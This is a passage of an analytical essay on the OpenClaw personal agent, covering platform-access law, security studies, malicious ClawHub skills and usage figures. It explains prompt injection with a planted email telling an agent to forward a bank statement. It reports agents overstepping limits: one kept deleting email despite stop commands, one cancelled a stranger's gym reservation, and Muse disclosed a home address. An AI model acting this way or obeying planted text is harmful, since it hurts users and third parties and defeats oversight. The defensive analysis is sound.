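When regulators first objected, WhatsApp said that chatbots put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. An assistant that people talk to all day probably does send more messages than a clinic. But Meta was willing to readmit assistants once they paid, which suggests that the strain was a cost it could cover rather than a technical limit.

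Meta also called the European order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The complaint has become fairer since June, because on 1 October Meta resumed charging ordinary businesses for replies to customers. A hotel in Spain now pays for replies that were free until then, while OpenAI can send the same kind of message free.

Fraud is a better reason for restricting automation. Someone who can run thousands of automated accounts can send scams to millions of people, and a messaging company can't always tell a helpful agent from a harmful one by its traffic. This is a reason to limit how many messages an account can send and to check who runs it. It doesn't justify treating Meta's assistant differently from a rival that passes the same checks.

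Access also matters to the people who exchange messages with OpenClaw's owner. By default, OpenClaw answers in a WhatsApp group only when someone mentions it, but it saves up to 50 earlier messages and gives them to the model as background. If the owner uses a hosted model, a friend's messages may go to Anthropic or OpenAI without the friend's agreement. OpenClaw's developers recognise that such messages are sensitive, and the software doesn't pass incoming WhatsApp messages to add-on programs unless the owner turns this on.

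An assistant on the Business Platform is less of a privacy problem because it receives only the messages people send to it. The European order opens this route, which exposes other people's messages the least, while OpenClaw uses the route that exposes them the most. Meta could respect both privacy and competition by letting users link an agent to selected chats and showing the other participants that the agent is present.

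### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

In the United States, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over an agent in its Comet browser that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's activity as ordinary browsing and breaking computer-hacking laws. A lower court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon while the case continued.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that order. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had illegally "accessed" Amazon's servers (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly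 limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Amazon could still win at trial because the lawsuit was not over, as Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) pointed out in August.

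The court was only judging, at an early stage, Amazon's chances of winning a claim about hacking, so Rijo's article goes too far in suggesting that no statute now lets retailers bar agents. A retailer might still have a claim under the terms its customers accept. It can also block an agent with technical measures or close the customer's account without going to court.

### Android and the Digital Markets Act

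The European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates the conduct of the largest platforms. Article 6(7) requires companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers to give other providers free and effective access to the same operating system features that their own services use. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must do this on Android, focusing on the features available to Gemini.

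An assistant on a phone needs access to other apps to carry out tasks for its user. FitzGerald notes that Gemini can use a person's phone apps to order food. A rival that has only an ordinary app's access to Android may be unable to do the same, even if its model is as good and the user would give permission.

Google objected that further rules could harm users' privacy and security. The Act allows for this concern by letting a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system with strictly necessary and proportionate measures, which it must justify. Under the Act, a binding decision on what Google must change was due within six months of the proceedings opening, by late July.

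### What someone running OpenClaw gains

The WhatsApp cases help companies a lot but individuals very little. The Business Platform's terms require users to confirm that they are acting for "a company or other legal entity" (Meta, 2025), and someone running OpenClaw at home usually isn't. The European order restores the old terms for makers of assistants, but it doesn't require Meta to tolerate Baileys or any other unofficial linked device.

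The OpenClaw Foundation is a legal entity, so it could in principle offer an assistant on the Business Platform for everyone in Europe. But users' messages would then pass through the foundation's account, which would defeat much of the purpose of running the Gateway at home. The platform also suits a chatbot better than an agent that acts without being asked. A business can reply freely only within 24 hours of the user's last message. After that, it needs a template that Meta has approved, and usually has to pay to send it. If the clinic cancelled an appointment three days after the user last wrote, OpenClaw could tell the user immediately through its linked device, but would need a template to do so on the Business Platform.

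A company that hosts OpenClaw for customers could use the platform more easily. Europeans might then get an assistant with an open harness in WhatsApp without risking their own accounts, though the host would hold their data.

The Amazon ruling is more useful to individuals. If the user is the one who accesses a website through Comet, that should be at least as true of a program the user has installed and configured on their own computer. OpenClaw's users in the western United States therefore have a better defense against an accusation of hacking, but they don't have a right to access. Meta can log out a linked device without suing anyone. If the law treats the agent's visits as the user's own, the user may also be responsible for any terms the agent breaks.

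Under the Digital Markets Act, the right to use Android's features belongs to providers of services and hardware. The foundation could plausibly claim it for an OpenClaw app, and EU users of the app would then benefit without applying to Google themselves. The right would cover only features that Google's own services can use, and it wouldn't require WhatsApp to accept OpenClaw's connection.

The Italian and European authorities acted swiftly, as FitzGerald says, but they helped rival companies that had products to distribute. To help the people he has in mind, regulators would have to require services to let users authorise an agent of their choice on their own accounts, and not suspend them simply for using it.

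## Does security require one company to control the whole agent?

If services had to let people authorise any agent they liked, strangers could easily manipulate some of those agents. A service could avoid this by trusting only agents that one company controls from end to end. El Maghraoui said OpenClaw challenged the idea that safety requires such control, but OpenClaw's security record in early 2026 seemed to support that idea.

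### How prompt injection works

A model receives one long text containing the user's request, the harness's instructions, the memory files and any email the agent has opened. It can't reliably tell instructions it should follow from material it should only read. Suppose the agent is looking for the clinic's reply about the dentist appointment and opens a stranger's email, which contains an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the latest bank statement. The agent already has access to the statement and a way to send it, so it can forward the statement if the model follows the instruction.

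Prompt injection does the most damage when an agent can read private data, receives text from strangers and can act, and an assistant that handles email has to do all three. Krebs on Security (2026) describes such agents as blurring the line between data and code. One expert told Fortune (2026) in February that more access makes them more interesting and more dangerous.

The model determines whether the agent follows the planted instruction. The harness determines what text reaches the model, which tools it can call and which actions need a person's approval. Both can fail in the same attack. Snyk, a security company, lists an OpenClaw flaw that let a model influenced by an attacker change settings reserved for the operator. The model should have ignored the attacker's text, and the harness should have blocked the change even if the model attempted it.

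An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose email OpenClaw deleted, had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction. *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces her screenshot, in which the agent keeps deleting email as she tells it three times in three minutes to stop. She had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

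That was mainly a failure of the harness, but in a case from August the model was more to blame. OpenClaw, running Claude Opus 4.6, found that an Australian gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the first person on a waiting list, then told its user that they had moved from fourth place to third.

### The same attacks on different models

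*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) measured how much of the risk depends on the model by testing six models in OpenClaw against the same attacks, without any added protection. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 83% of the attacks, and DeepSeek V3.2 blocked 17%.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) found much smaller differences between three other models. Prompt injection succeeded in 37% of attempts with GPT-5.2, 35% with Llama-4-Maverick and 31% with DeepSeek-R1. Without injection, the failure rate was between 7% and 10%. Added defences lowered the injection success rate for every model, but not to zero. DeepSeek models came last in one study and first in the other, though the studies tested different versions, so a model's resistance to one set of attacks is a poor guide to its resistance to another.

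*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 test cases with GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. With both models, OpenClaw was weak at resisting attempts to find out what was on the user's system. Attacks succeeded more often in more categories with Kimi than with GPT-5.4 mini. The Forrester analyst chose Kimi K2.5 after Anthropic's price change in April, so an OpenClaw user who switches models to save money may also get an agent that is easier to attack.

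These results give some support to the view that a safety-conscious lab should supply the model, but they don't show that the lab has to supply the rest of the agent. Claude blocked 83% of the attacks while running in OpenClaw. None of these studies tried the same attacks on Claude Cowork, Gemini Spark or Muse, so they can't show whether an integrated agent is safer than OpenClaw running the same model. All of the models tested are several generations old.

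### Flaws and exposed installations

OpenClaw's own code also had serious flaws. Firecrawl, which sells a browser sandbox for agents, reports that an audit in January found 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them at the highest severity level. An article on HackerNoob.tips, written by an OpenClaw agent, described an early flaw that let an attacker take over an installation after a single click by its owner.

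Many owners had also made their installations reachable from the internet. Firecrawl cites a scan by the security company Bitsight, which found more than 40,000 public installations and judged 63% of them open to remote attack. In April, another company, Cyera, disclosed four more flaws, which OpenClaw's maintainers have since fixed. Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports about 245,000 exposed servers. These counts cover installations that attackers could reach, whether or not anyone broke into them. The Gateway accepts only local connections by default, so many of these owners had probably changed that setting, for example to reach an agent on a rented server.

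Steinberger defends the project in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. Between 10 January and 30 April, people filed 1,309 security reports. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They published 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Some of the rejected reports described only the agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended feature.

He also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found what he calls "ugly failures". He says they disabled OpenClaw's guardrails, gave the agents broad access to the computer and used no sandbox, but presented the results as typical. He writes that OpenClaw is meant for "one trusted person per agent", so anyone else who can instruct an agent can also use its tools. He is right that disabling the guardrails makes the results less representative.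 The missing sandbox is a weaker objection because OpenClaw has no sandbox by default. TechSpot reported that this was still true of version 2.0 in August.

By September, the code seemed to be in better condition. The security firm Trail of Bits found 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). In some cases, a long-running task could keep using access that its owner had withdrawn. The maintainers fixed every flaw they could act on. The drop from 512 flaws to 24 doesn't measure the improvement, because Trail of Bits counted only confirmed flaws and much of the code had changed since January.

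Trail of Bits did this work under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which security engineers check findings before passing them to a project's maintainers. OpenClaw needed this help because 57% of the reports it received by the end of April were invalid.

### Malicious skills

Attackers also published harmful skills on ClawHub, the project's directory. On 4 February, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer security team, warned that researchers had found more than 230 in less than a week, many disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) explains that the skills' instructions tricked people into installing the malware themselves. A document from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, also has a section on OpenClaw's risks.

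Estimates of the problem vary widely. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early finding by Bitdefender that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. TechInformed reported Snyk's figures, which cover carelessly written skills as well as malicious ones. *Technical Report* (2026) counted only skills its researchers had confirmed by hand, and noted that the true total was higher because they had not had time to review everything their scanner flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports ClawHub's own verdicts and an earlier audit by Koi, another security company.

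| Who checked | Skills checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, in an early audit | 2,857 | 341 malicious, later updated to 824 as ClawHub grew |
| Snyk, in an early scan | 3,984 | 283 with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys |
| *Technical Report*, published in May | A historical copy of ClawHub | 76 confirmed malicious by hand |
| ClawHub's automated review, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 malicious and 25,504 suspicious |

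OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill published on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's announcement, VirusTotal first looks for an existing verdict on the same files. If there is none, an AI model examines the instructions and code and reports what they do. ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal considers harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones from download. It also has every skill rescanned daily in case a verdict changes. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can contain harmful instructions in ordinary language that no virus scanner would recognise.

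In June, ClawHub added SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for skills that do something other than their stated purpose. An OpenAI model now uses the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a search for dangerous code to give each skill a verdict. OpenClaw also attaches a card to each skill that shows who published it and what the scanners found.

The scanners rarely agree. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the skills with any warning were flagged by only one scanner. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, while 50 had no warning from any scanner. ClawHub judged those 50 on other evidence, such as where they came from. The scanners look for different things, so any one of them alone would miss a lot.

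The table's 12% and 0.3% figures were measured in different ways, so they don't show that scanning reduced the share of malicious skills. The 12% comes from Koi's audit of a small directory in the middle of an attack, while ClawHub's 0.3% comes from an AI model's verdicts on skills that were still public after earlier removals. Koc and colleagues measured how much scanners agreed with each other. They didn't measure how many attacks scanning prevented, and they deliberately don't estimate how common malicious skills are.

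Some harmful skills still got through. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that the screening had not blocked, including one that evaded scanners because its file was too big. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them. Two contained no conventional malware. One of these made the agent recommend financial products through links that paid the skill's author, the kind of steering that FitzGerald fears from large companies. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) also found many danger signs after the first clean-up, as attackers replaced the skills that ClawHub had removed. Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such skills and Tencent sells OpenClaw hosting, so both benefit from customers' concern, but the fact that ClawHub removed the five skills supports Unit 42's account.

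Scanning also produces false alarms. ClawHub labelled 38% of skills suspicious, including a television remote control written by one of OpenClaw's maintainers. In one month, authors appealed about 460 times against warnings that Steinberger says were mistaken. If more than a third of skills carry a warning, users will probably learn to ignore it.

### Muse, dots and Copilot

Meta launched Muse in September "despite internal concerns that the technology mismanages its access to sensitive personal data", according to Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026). Within weeks, Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person over, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Meta had also tried using human contractors to handle Muse's phone calls, but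 rolled back the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns.

Meta made the model, the harness, the security program and the cloud computer, and Muse still gave out the address. Having one company control every part therefore doesn't guarantee safety, although one incident isn't enough to tell whether Muse fails more or less often than OpenClaw.

OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model the day before it announced dots, which run on the older GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions. The delay shows the value of a lab that tests its models and is willing to hold one back. The delay also protected OpenClaw's users, because they couldn't rent the model. They have less protection with open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw after release.

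Microsoft's Copilot has also been vulnerable to prompt injection. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

OpenClaw has many more known flaws than these products, but the numbers aren't comparable. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code, and Steinberger notes that finding a flaw in such a famous project helps a researcher's career. Outsiders can't read the code that runs Muse on Meta's servers, so they learn about its problems mainly from employees, journalists and users. Reuters reported that people inside Meta were worried, but its readers can't check whether Meta addressed their concerns.

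### What one company can do better

A single company can fix its agent for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. OpenClaw shipped 106 releases in 230 days, then went nearly seven weeks without one while the project prepared version 2.0. A release protects only the people who install it, so a server that nobody updates can run a vulnerable version for years.

Central control is also risky, because a serious flaw in Meta's cloud could expose every Muse user at once. OpenClaw's installations run in many places with different settings, but an attacker can search the internet for them automatically.

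Integrated products also tend to have safer defaults. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine from its first release. OpenClaw 2.0 improved by keeping passwords out of chats and away from the model, and by making one-time approvals expire if an automated task starts behaving differently. But it stores those passwords unencrypted on the user's disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

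OpenClaw could turn its sandbox on by default without giving up its open code or its choice of models. This would make it less convenient, because many people install OpenClaw to give an agent full access to their computer. A company selling to millions of people who will never read the settings has more reason to accept that trade-off.

Liability is also simpler with one company. An employer that buys Autopilot has a contract with Microsoft. If a malicious skill makes OpenClaw leak a customer's records, the skill's author may be anonymous, and OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims any warranty. But a company can still try to shift the risk to its customers, as Google seemed to do when it warned that Spark might act without asking.

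### What open code allows

Outsiders can inspect OpenClaw and repair it without waiting for permission. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort reported in February that his company's AI system had found 15 flaws in about two weeks and helped fix them. He also observed that very few of OpenClaw's users were auditing it. Open code is safer only if someone competent reads it. OpenClaw attracted such readers after it became famous, but a similar agent with a few hundred users may never attract them.

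OpenClaw also publicly checks proposed changes against 148 rules, each based on an earlier report or review, to catch repeats of past flaws.

Users can also decide how far to isolate the agent. They can put it on a separate computer, give it its own email account, or run several agents with different access, as Omar Shahine did for his family. For companies, Steinberger recommends separate agents and passwords for groups that don't trust each other. An isolated setup can be safer than a product that connects one agent to everything, but only if the user knows how to set it up and keeps it isolated.

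### A separate security layer

Most of these protections don't have to come from the company that made the model. Nvidia's OpenShell and Microsoft's controls for Autopilot both work from outside the agent, and even Meta has a separate program check what Muse does. Such a program has to be able to stop the agent when the model makes a mistake, and this doesn't depend on who trained the model.

But a security layer is also software, with flaws of its own. The most severe of the four flaws Cyera disclosed, rated 9.6 out of 10, was in the OpenShell sandbox and let an attacker write files outside it. In August, researchers found that a network setting in NemoClaw let malicious websites reach a model running on the user's computer and plant lasting instructions in the agent (Waqas, 2026, *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents*). This put people running a model locally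 at risk, and users who care most about privacy often choose that setup.

A layer also needs rules for what to block. OpenClaw can send its internet traffic through a proxy, a program that refuses connections to forbidden addresses, but some software can bypass it. The developers say their protections for files are "not a sandbox". It is easy to write a rule against deleting files but much harder to write one against sending someone's address to the wrong person, because sending addresses is part of an assistant's job.

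Asking the user to approve each action doesn't fully solve this. OpenClaw's developers say that requests arrive faster than people can read them, so users turn approvals off within minutes. Meta's executives had the same worry about Muse. OpenClaw is experimenting with approvals that take the current task into account. People using OpenAI's models can have a second agent review actions instead of a person, but that agent is also a model and can make mistakes.

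The most promising protection limits what an agent can do while it reads untrusted text. Firecrawl advises OpenClaw users to give such text to a separate agent that can only read. OpenAI built a similar limit into dots, whose unsolicited research uses tools that can't send messages, change connected apps or control a browser.

In the dentist example, one agent would read the inbox and pass on only the date and time of the new appointment. A second agent, which never sees the emails, would update the calendar. A malicious email could still cause a wrong entry, but it could not get the bank statement sent to a stranger.

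## How many people use OpenClaw and its rivals

Splitting an inbox between two agents would make OpenClaw safer, but it would complicate a setup that was already too hard for many people. In China, small businesses that had charged to install OpenClaw were soon charging to remove it and recover files it had deleted, according to an April column in the Taipei Times (2026). It is hard to know how many people kept using it because even its developers can't count their users.

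### What OpenClaw's developers can count

Each installation checks for a newer version once a day. According to OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks*, the request includes the version, operating system and processor type, but nothing that identifies the machine. The developers therefore can't tell whether today's requests come from the same installations as yesterday's. This prevents them from analyzing retention, a tradeoff they consider worthwhile. Users can choose to share which chat apps and model companies they have set up, but those reports don't identify the machine either.

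The number of update checks in a day would still give a rough count of running installations. OpenClaw's developers have also designed a more careful count but have not switched it on, and they warn that it would measure installations, "not people or engagement". Someone with OpenClaw on both a laptop and a rented server would count twice, and a server its owner had forgotten about would keep checking for updates.

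In July, the foundation nevertheless reported "4.5 million new claws being born every week". Its post doesn't define a claw or explain how they were counted. The figure almost certainly doesn't represent new users alone, since twenty weeks at that rate would add 90 million people, and Mark Zuckerberg guessed in April that perhaps a few million could install and configure such an agent. It may count downloads or new agents, and one person can create several agents. It also covers only new claws, so it doesn't show how many stay in use.

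Fang (2026) wrote in *China's OpenClaw craze* on 1 April that OpenClaw had reached 20 million monthly active users in a single month. The project has no way to count monthly users, so this is at best an estimate. The 245,000 exposed servers that Clawspiral reported are a much lower count, but they were running OpenClaw when scanned. If that report is accurate, the true number of installations was higher, because the default settings hide installations from such scans.

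### Stars and downloads

OpenClaw had 196,000 GitHub stars in mid-February by Willison's count, and 226,887 by the end of the month according to the Openclaw Newsletter. Snyk listed 353,800 in the spring. In early September, ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026), an AI-written summary of a blog post, put the total at about 389,000. OpenClaw had therefore collected about nine-tenths of its stars by spring. The slowdown suggests that fewer people were discovering it, but it doesn't show whether earlier users had left, since people rarely remove a star from a program they no longer use.

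Downloads reflect use a little more closely. Most available figures come from npm, a public directory of software packages, which recorded 1.2 million OpenClaw downloads a week in late February and 1.6 million in the spring. In April, BestHub's *Can OpenClaw’s Hype Survive After Downloads Halve and Daily Updates Spark Backlash?* reported that downloads had halved and that Google searches for OpenClaw were almost back to their level before the craze.

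*npm downloads*, a guide from Amplifying, a firm that tracks coding agents, explains why download counts mislead. A company's automated testing system can download the same package thousands of times. For one week in early May, daily downloads of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell back. Drops can also mislead. Claude Code's weekly downloads fell from about 13 million to 8 million in late April because Anthropic had started recommending a different way to install it.

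OpenClaw's frequent releases make its download figures even harder to interpret. It released 106 versions in 230 days, or more than three a week. At that rate, half a million people installing every version would account for all 1.6 million weekly downloads without any new users. The nearly seven weeks without a release before version 2.0 would have cut downloads sharply even if no one had stopped using it.

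Search interest has a similar weakness. People search for a program when they hear about it or can't get it to work, and someone who has used it happily for six months may never search for it.

### Hermes Agent and the count of tokens

A harness uses tokens only when it is running, so token counts are better evidence of use than stars or downloads. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, publishes the number of tokens used by each app that has opted in to tracking. By this measure, Hermes Agent overtook OpenClaw in May as the most used personal agent. Nous Research, a New York AI lab, launched Hermes in February. Like OpenClaw, it is open source and works with different companies' models. It keeps a memory between conversations, runs scheduled tasks and writes new skills for itself from experience.

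The table combines figures from RoboRhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw's OpenRouter Top Spot*, Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?*, and OpenRouter. The November figures appear to be daily, like the rest, because 30 days at that rate would roughly match the monthly total OpenRouter gave for Hermes.

| Date in 2026 | OpenClaw, tokens a day | Hermes Agent, tokens a day | Hermes as a multiple of OpenClaw |
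|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | 186 billion | 224 billion | 1.2 |
| 26 May | 154 billion | 629 billion | 4.1 |
| 24 November | 488 billion | 1,750 billion | 3.6 |

OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter roughly tripled between late May and late November, which suggests that many people were still using it. But other apps grew faster. Amplifying recorded OpenClaw falling from second place to about fourth as Hermes rose, and by 4 December OpenClaw was ninth.

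On that day, OpenRouter's page for OpenClaw listed 10.5 trillion "total tokens". That figure probably covers 30 days, since CodeSOTA's *Hermes Agent* (2026) labels a similar total for Hermes that way. RoboRhythms read the equivalent figure in May as a lifetime total, but a lifetime total cannot fall, and OpenClaw's fell from 9.17 trillion on 10 May to 6.25 trillion on 26 May.

Estimating the number of users from token counts is guesswork. At 20,000 tokens each, an OpenClaw installation's half-hourly checks use 960,000 tokens a day, so about half a million installations that nobody ever used could account for all 488 billion daily tokens. The same total could also come from 1.2 million tasks a day, each using as many tokens as the dentist appointment, and those might come from 120,000 people who each assigned ten.

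Token counts are also a rough way to compare how many people use the two agents. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, some users complain that Hermes needs more tokens for its work, so its lead in tokens may overstate its lead in users. A preview model from the Chinese company StepFun accounted for 29% of OpenClaw's tokens in the 4 December figures, and a change in that model's price or availability could alter OpenClaw's total even if its number of users stayed the same.

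OpenRouter's figures also exclude everyone who gets a model some other way. When someone moves from a subscription to OpenRouter, as the Forrester analyst did after Anthropic's price change, the figures rise even though OpenClaw has gained no users. Nous Research can't provide the missing numbers for Hermes because it collects no usage data from the program.

A tally by Kilo, which makes a coding agent, is one of the few attempts to count people who switched. flyingpenguin's *50% Abandon OpenClaw for Hermes* reports that about 35% had stayed with OpenClaw, 30% had moved to Hermes and 20% used both. The headline's 50% includes the people who used both, so 55% were still using OpenClaw. It isn't known how Kilo chose the people it counted, so these shares can't be applied to OpenClaw's users as a whole. Those who switched liked Hermes's easier setup and better default memory, while those who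 stayed mentioned OpenClaw's connections to other services and its large collection of skills.

### OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw's developers tried to fix the setup problem with version 2.0, released at the end of August. They had planned only to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, but the release grew to include over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all the project had ever accepted. The new setup process removed most of the old configuration, and users could finish setting up the agent by talking to it.

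The examples in OpenClaw's announcement were also more focused on home life than before. In one, the agent monitors a parent's inbox for school emails and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. The Chinese outlet ifanr, which described OpenClaw in its headline as a lobster that had nearly gone cold, saw the release as a move from a developer tool towards a product for ordinary people. It pointed out that each choice OpenClaw had offered its early users was another setting for a beginner to understand.

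According to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, some of the first people to upgrade had no trouble, while others found that their Gateway had stopped working, their scheduled tasks had disappeared or OpenClaw could no longer sign in to their model. A programmer can usually fix these problems, but a parent who relies on OpenClaw for homework reminders might not notice that they had stopped.

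The release came after the craze had faded in China, where it had been strongest. On 1 September, Capelouto (2026) recalled in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that grandmothers had been installing OpenClaw earlier in the year, and quoted a Chinese technology outlet that now called it a "relic of the past". Interest had faded mainly because the software was difficult and tokens were expensive. By then, the United States had more running copies than China.

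Version 2.0 addressed the difficulty more than the cost, and it's unclear how many ordinary people it attracted. The release had 569 first-time contributors, but they submitted code changes, so they are evidence of interest among programmers. OpenClaw's higher token use in November could equally have come from new users or from existing users giving their agents more to do.

### Chatbot users and agent users

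OpenAI said at the end of September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly totals. But both companies have so many more users than OpenClaw that the difference hardly matters here. Even Fang's 20 million would be less than 2% of OpenAI's weekly total.

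But the 1.2 billion includes people who ask ChatGPT for a recipe without using an agent. The companies' agents, which are the real rivals to OpenClaw, reach fewer people, because most of them require a paid plan and Muse, the free one, launched only in the United States. There seem to be no public user counts for Muse, dots, Gemini Spark or Claude Cowork.

The chatbot figures are better evidence of how quickly these agents could grow. If one in fifty of OpenAI's weekly users started using a dot, that would be 24 million people, and none of them would have to find, install or maintain a new program. OpenAI would have to pay for the computers, but OpenClaw has no comparable audience.

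The companies can also measure whether customers stay. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts from a panel of American consumers, found that 80.4% of people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025 were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. Among those who were paying for both, 72.5% were still paying for ChatGPT. The panel may miss some cancellations, and the figures cover people paying for ChatGPT in general, not for an agent. OpenClaw is free, so outsiders can't use receipts to track whether its users stay.

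### OpenClaw alone or all open agents

OpenRouter counts OpenClaw and Hermes by the same method, so their usage can be compared. The available numbers aren't enough to compare open agents with the companies' own. On 24 November, Claude Code used 1.86 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, slightly more than Hermes, but many of its users have Claude subscriptions and never appear there. Muse and dots don't appear in the published rankings.

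OpenClaw's usage alone is the right measure of the OpenClaw Foundation's success. For the market as a whole, counting all open agents together makes more sense, since a person who moves from OpenClaw to Hermes can still choose among models and has not become a customer of Meta's or OpenAI's agent. The choice makes a large difference because OpenClaw accounted for only 22% of the tokens that it and Hermes used on 24 November. Its fall in the rankings was therefore largely a shift from one open agent to another.

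Adding the agents' user counts together would count twice anyone who uses both, and Kilo's tally suggests that many people do. OpenRouter also lists Hermes alongside coding tools such as Claude Code, so people used some of Hermes's tokens for programming rather than for tasks such as managing their calendar or email.

Products built on OpenClaw's code are harder to classify. One reasonable test is whether the user can freely switch models and move the memory files elsewhere. A hosted copy of OpenClaw that allows both counts toward the open total, even if a large company runs the server. Microsoft's Autopilot doesn't count, because it restricts the choice of model.
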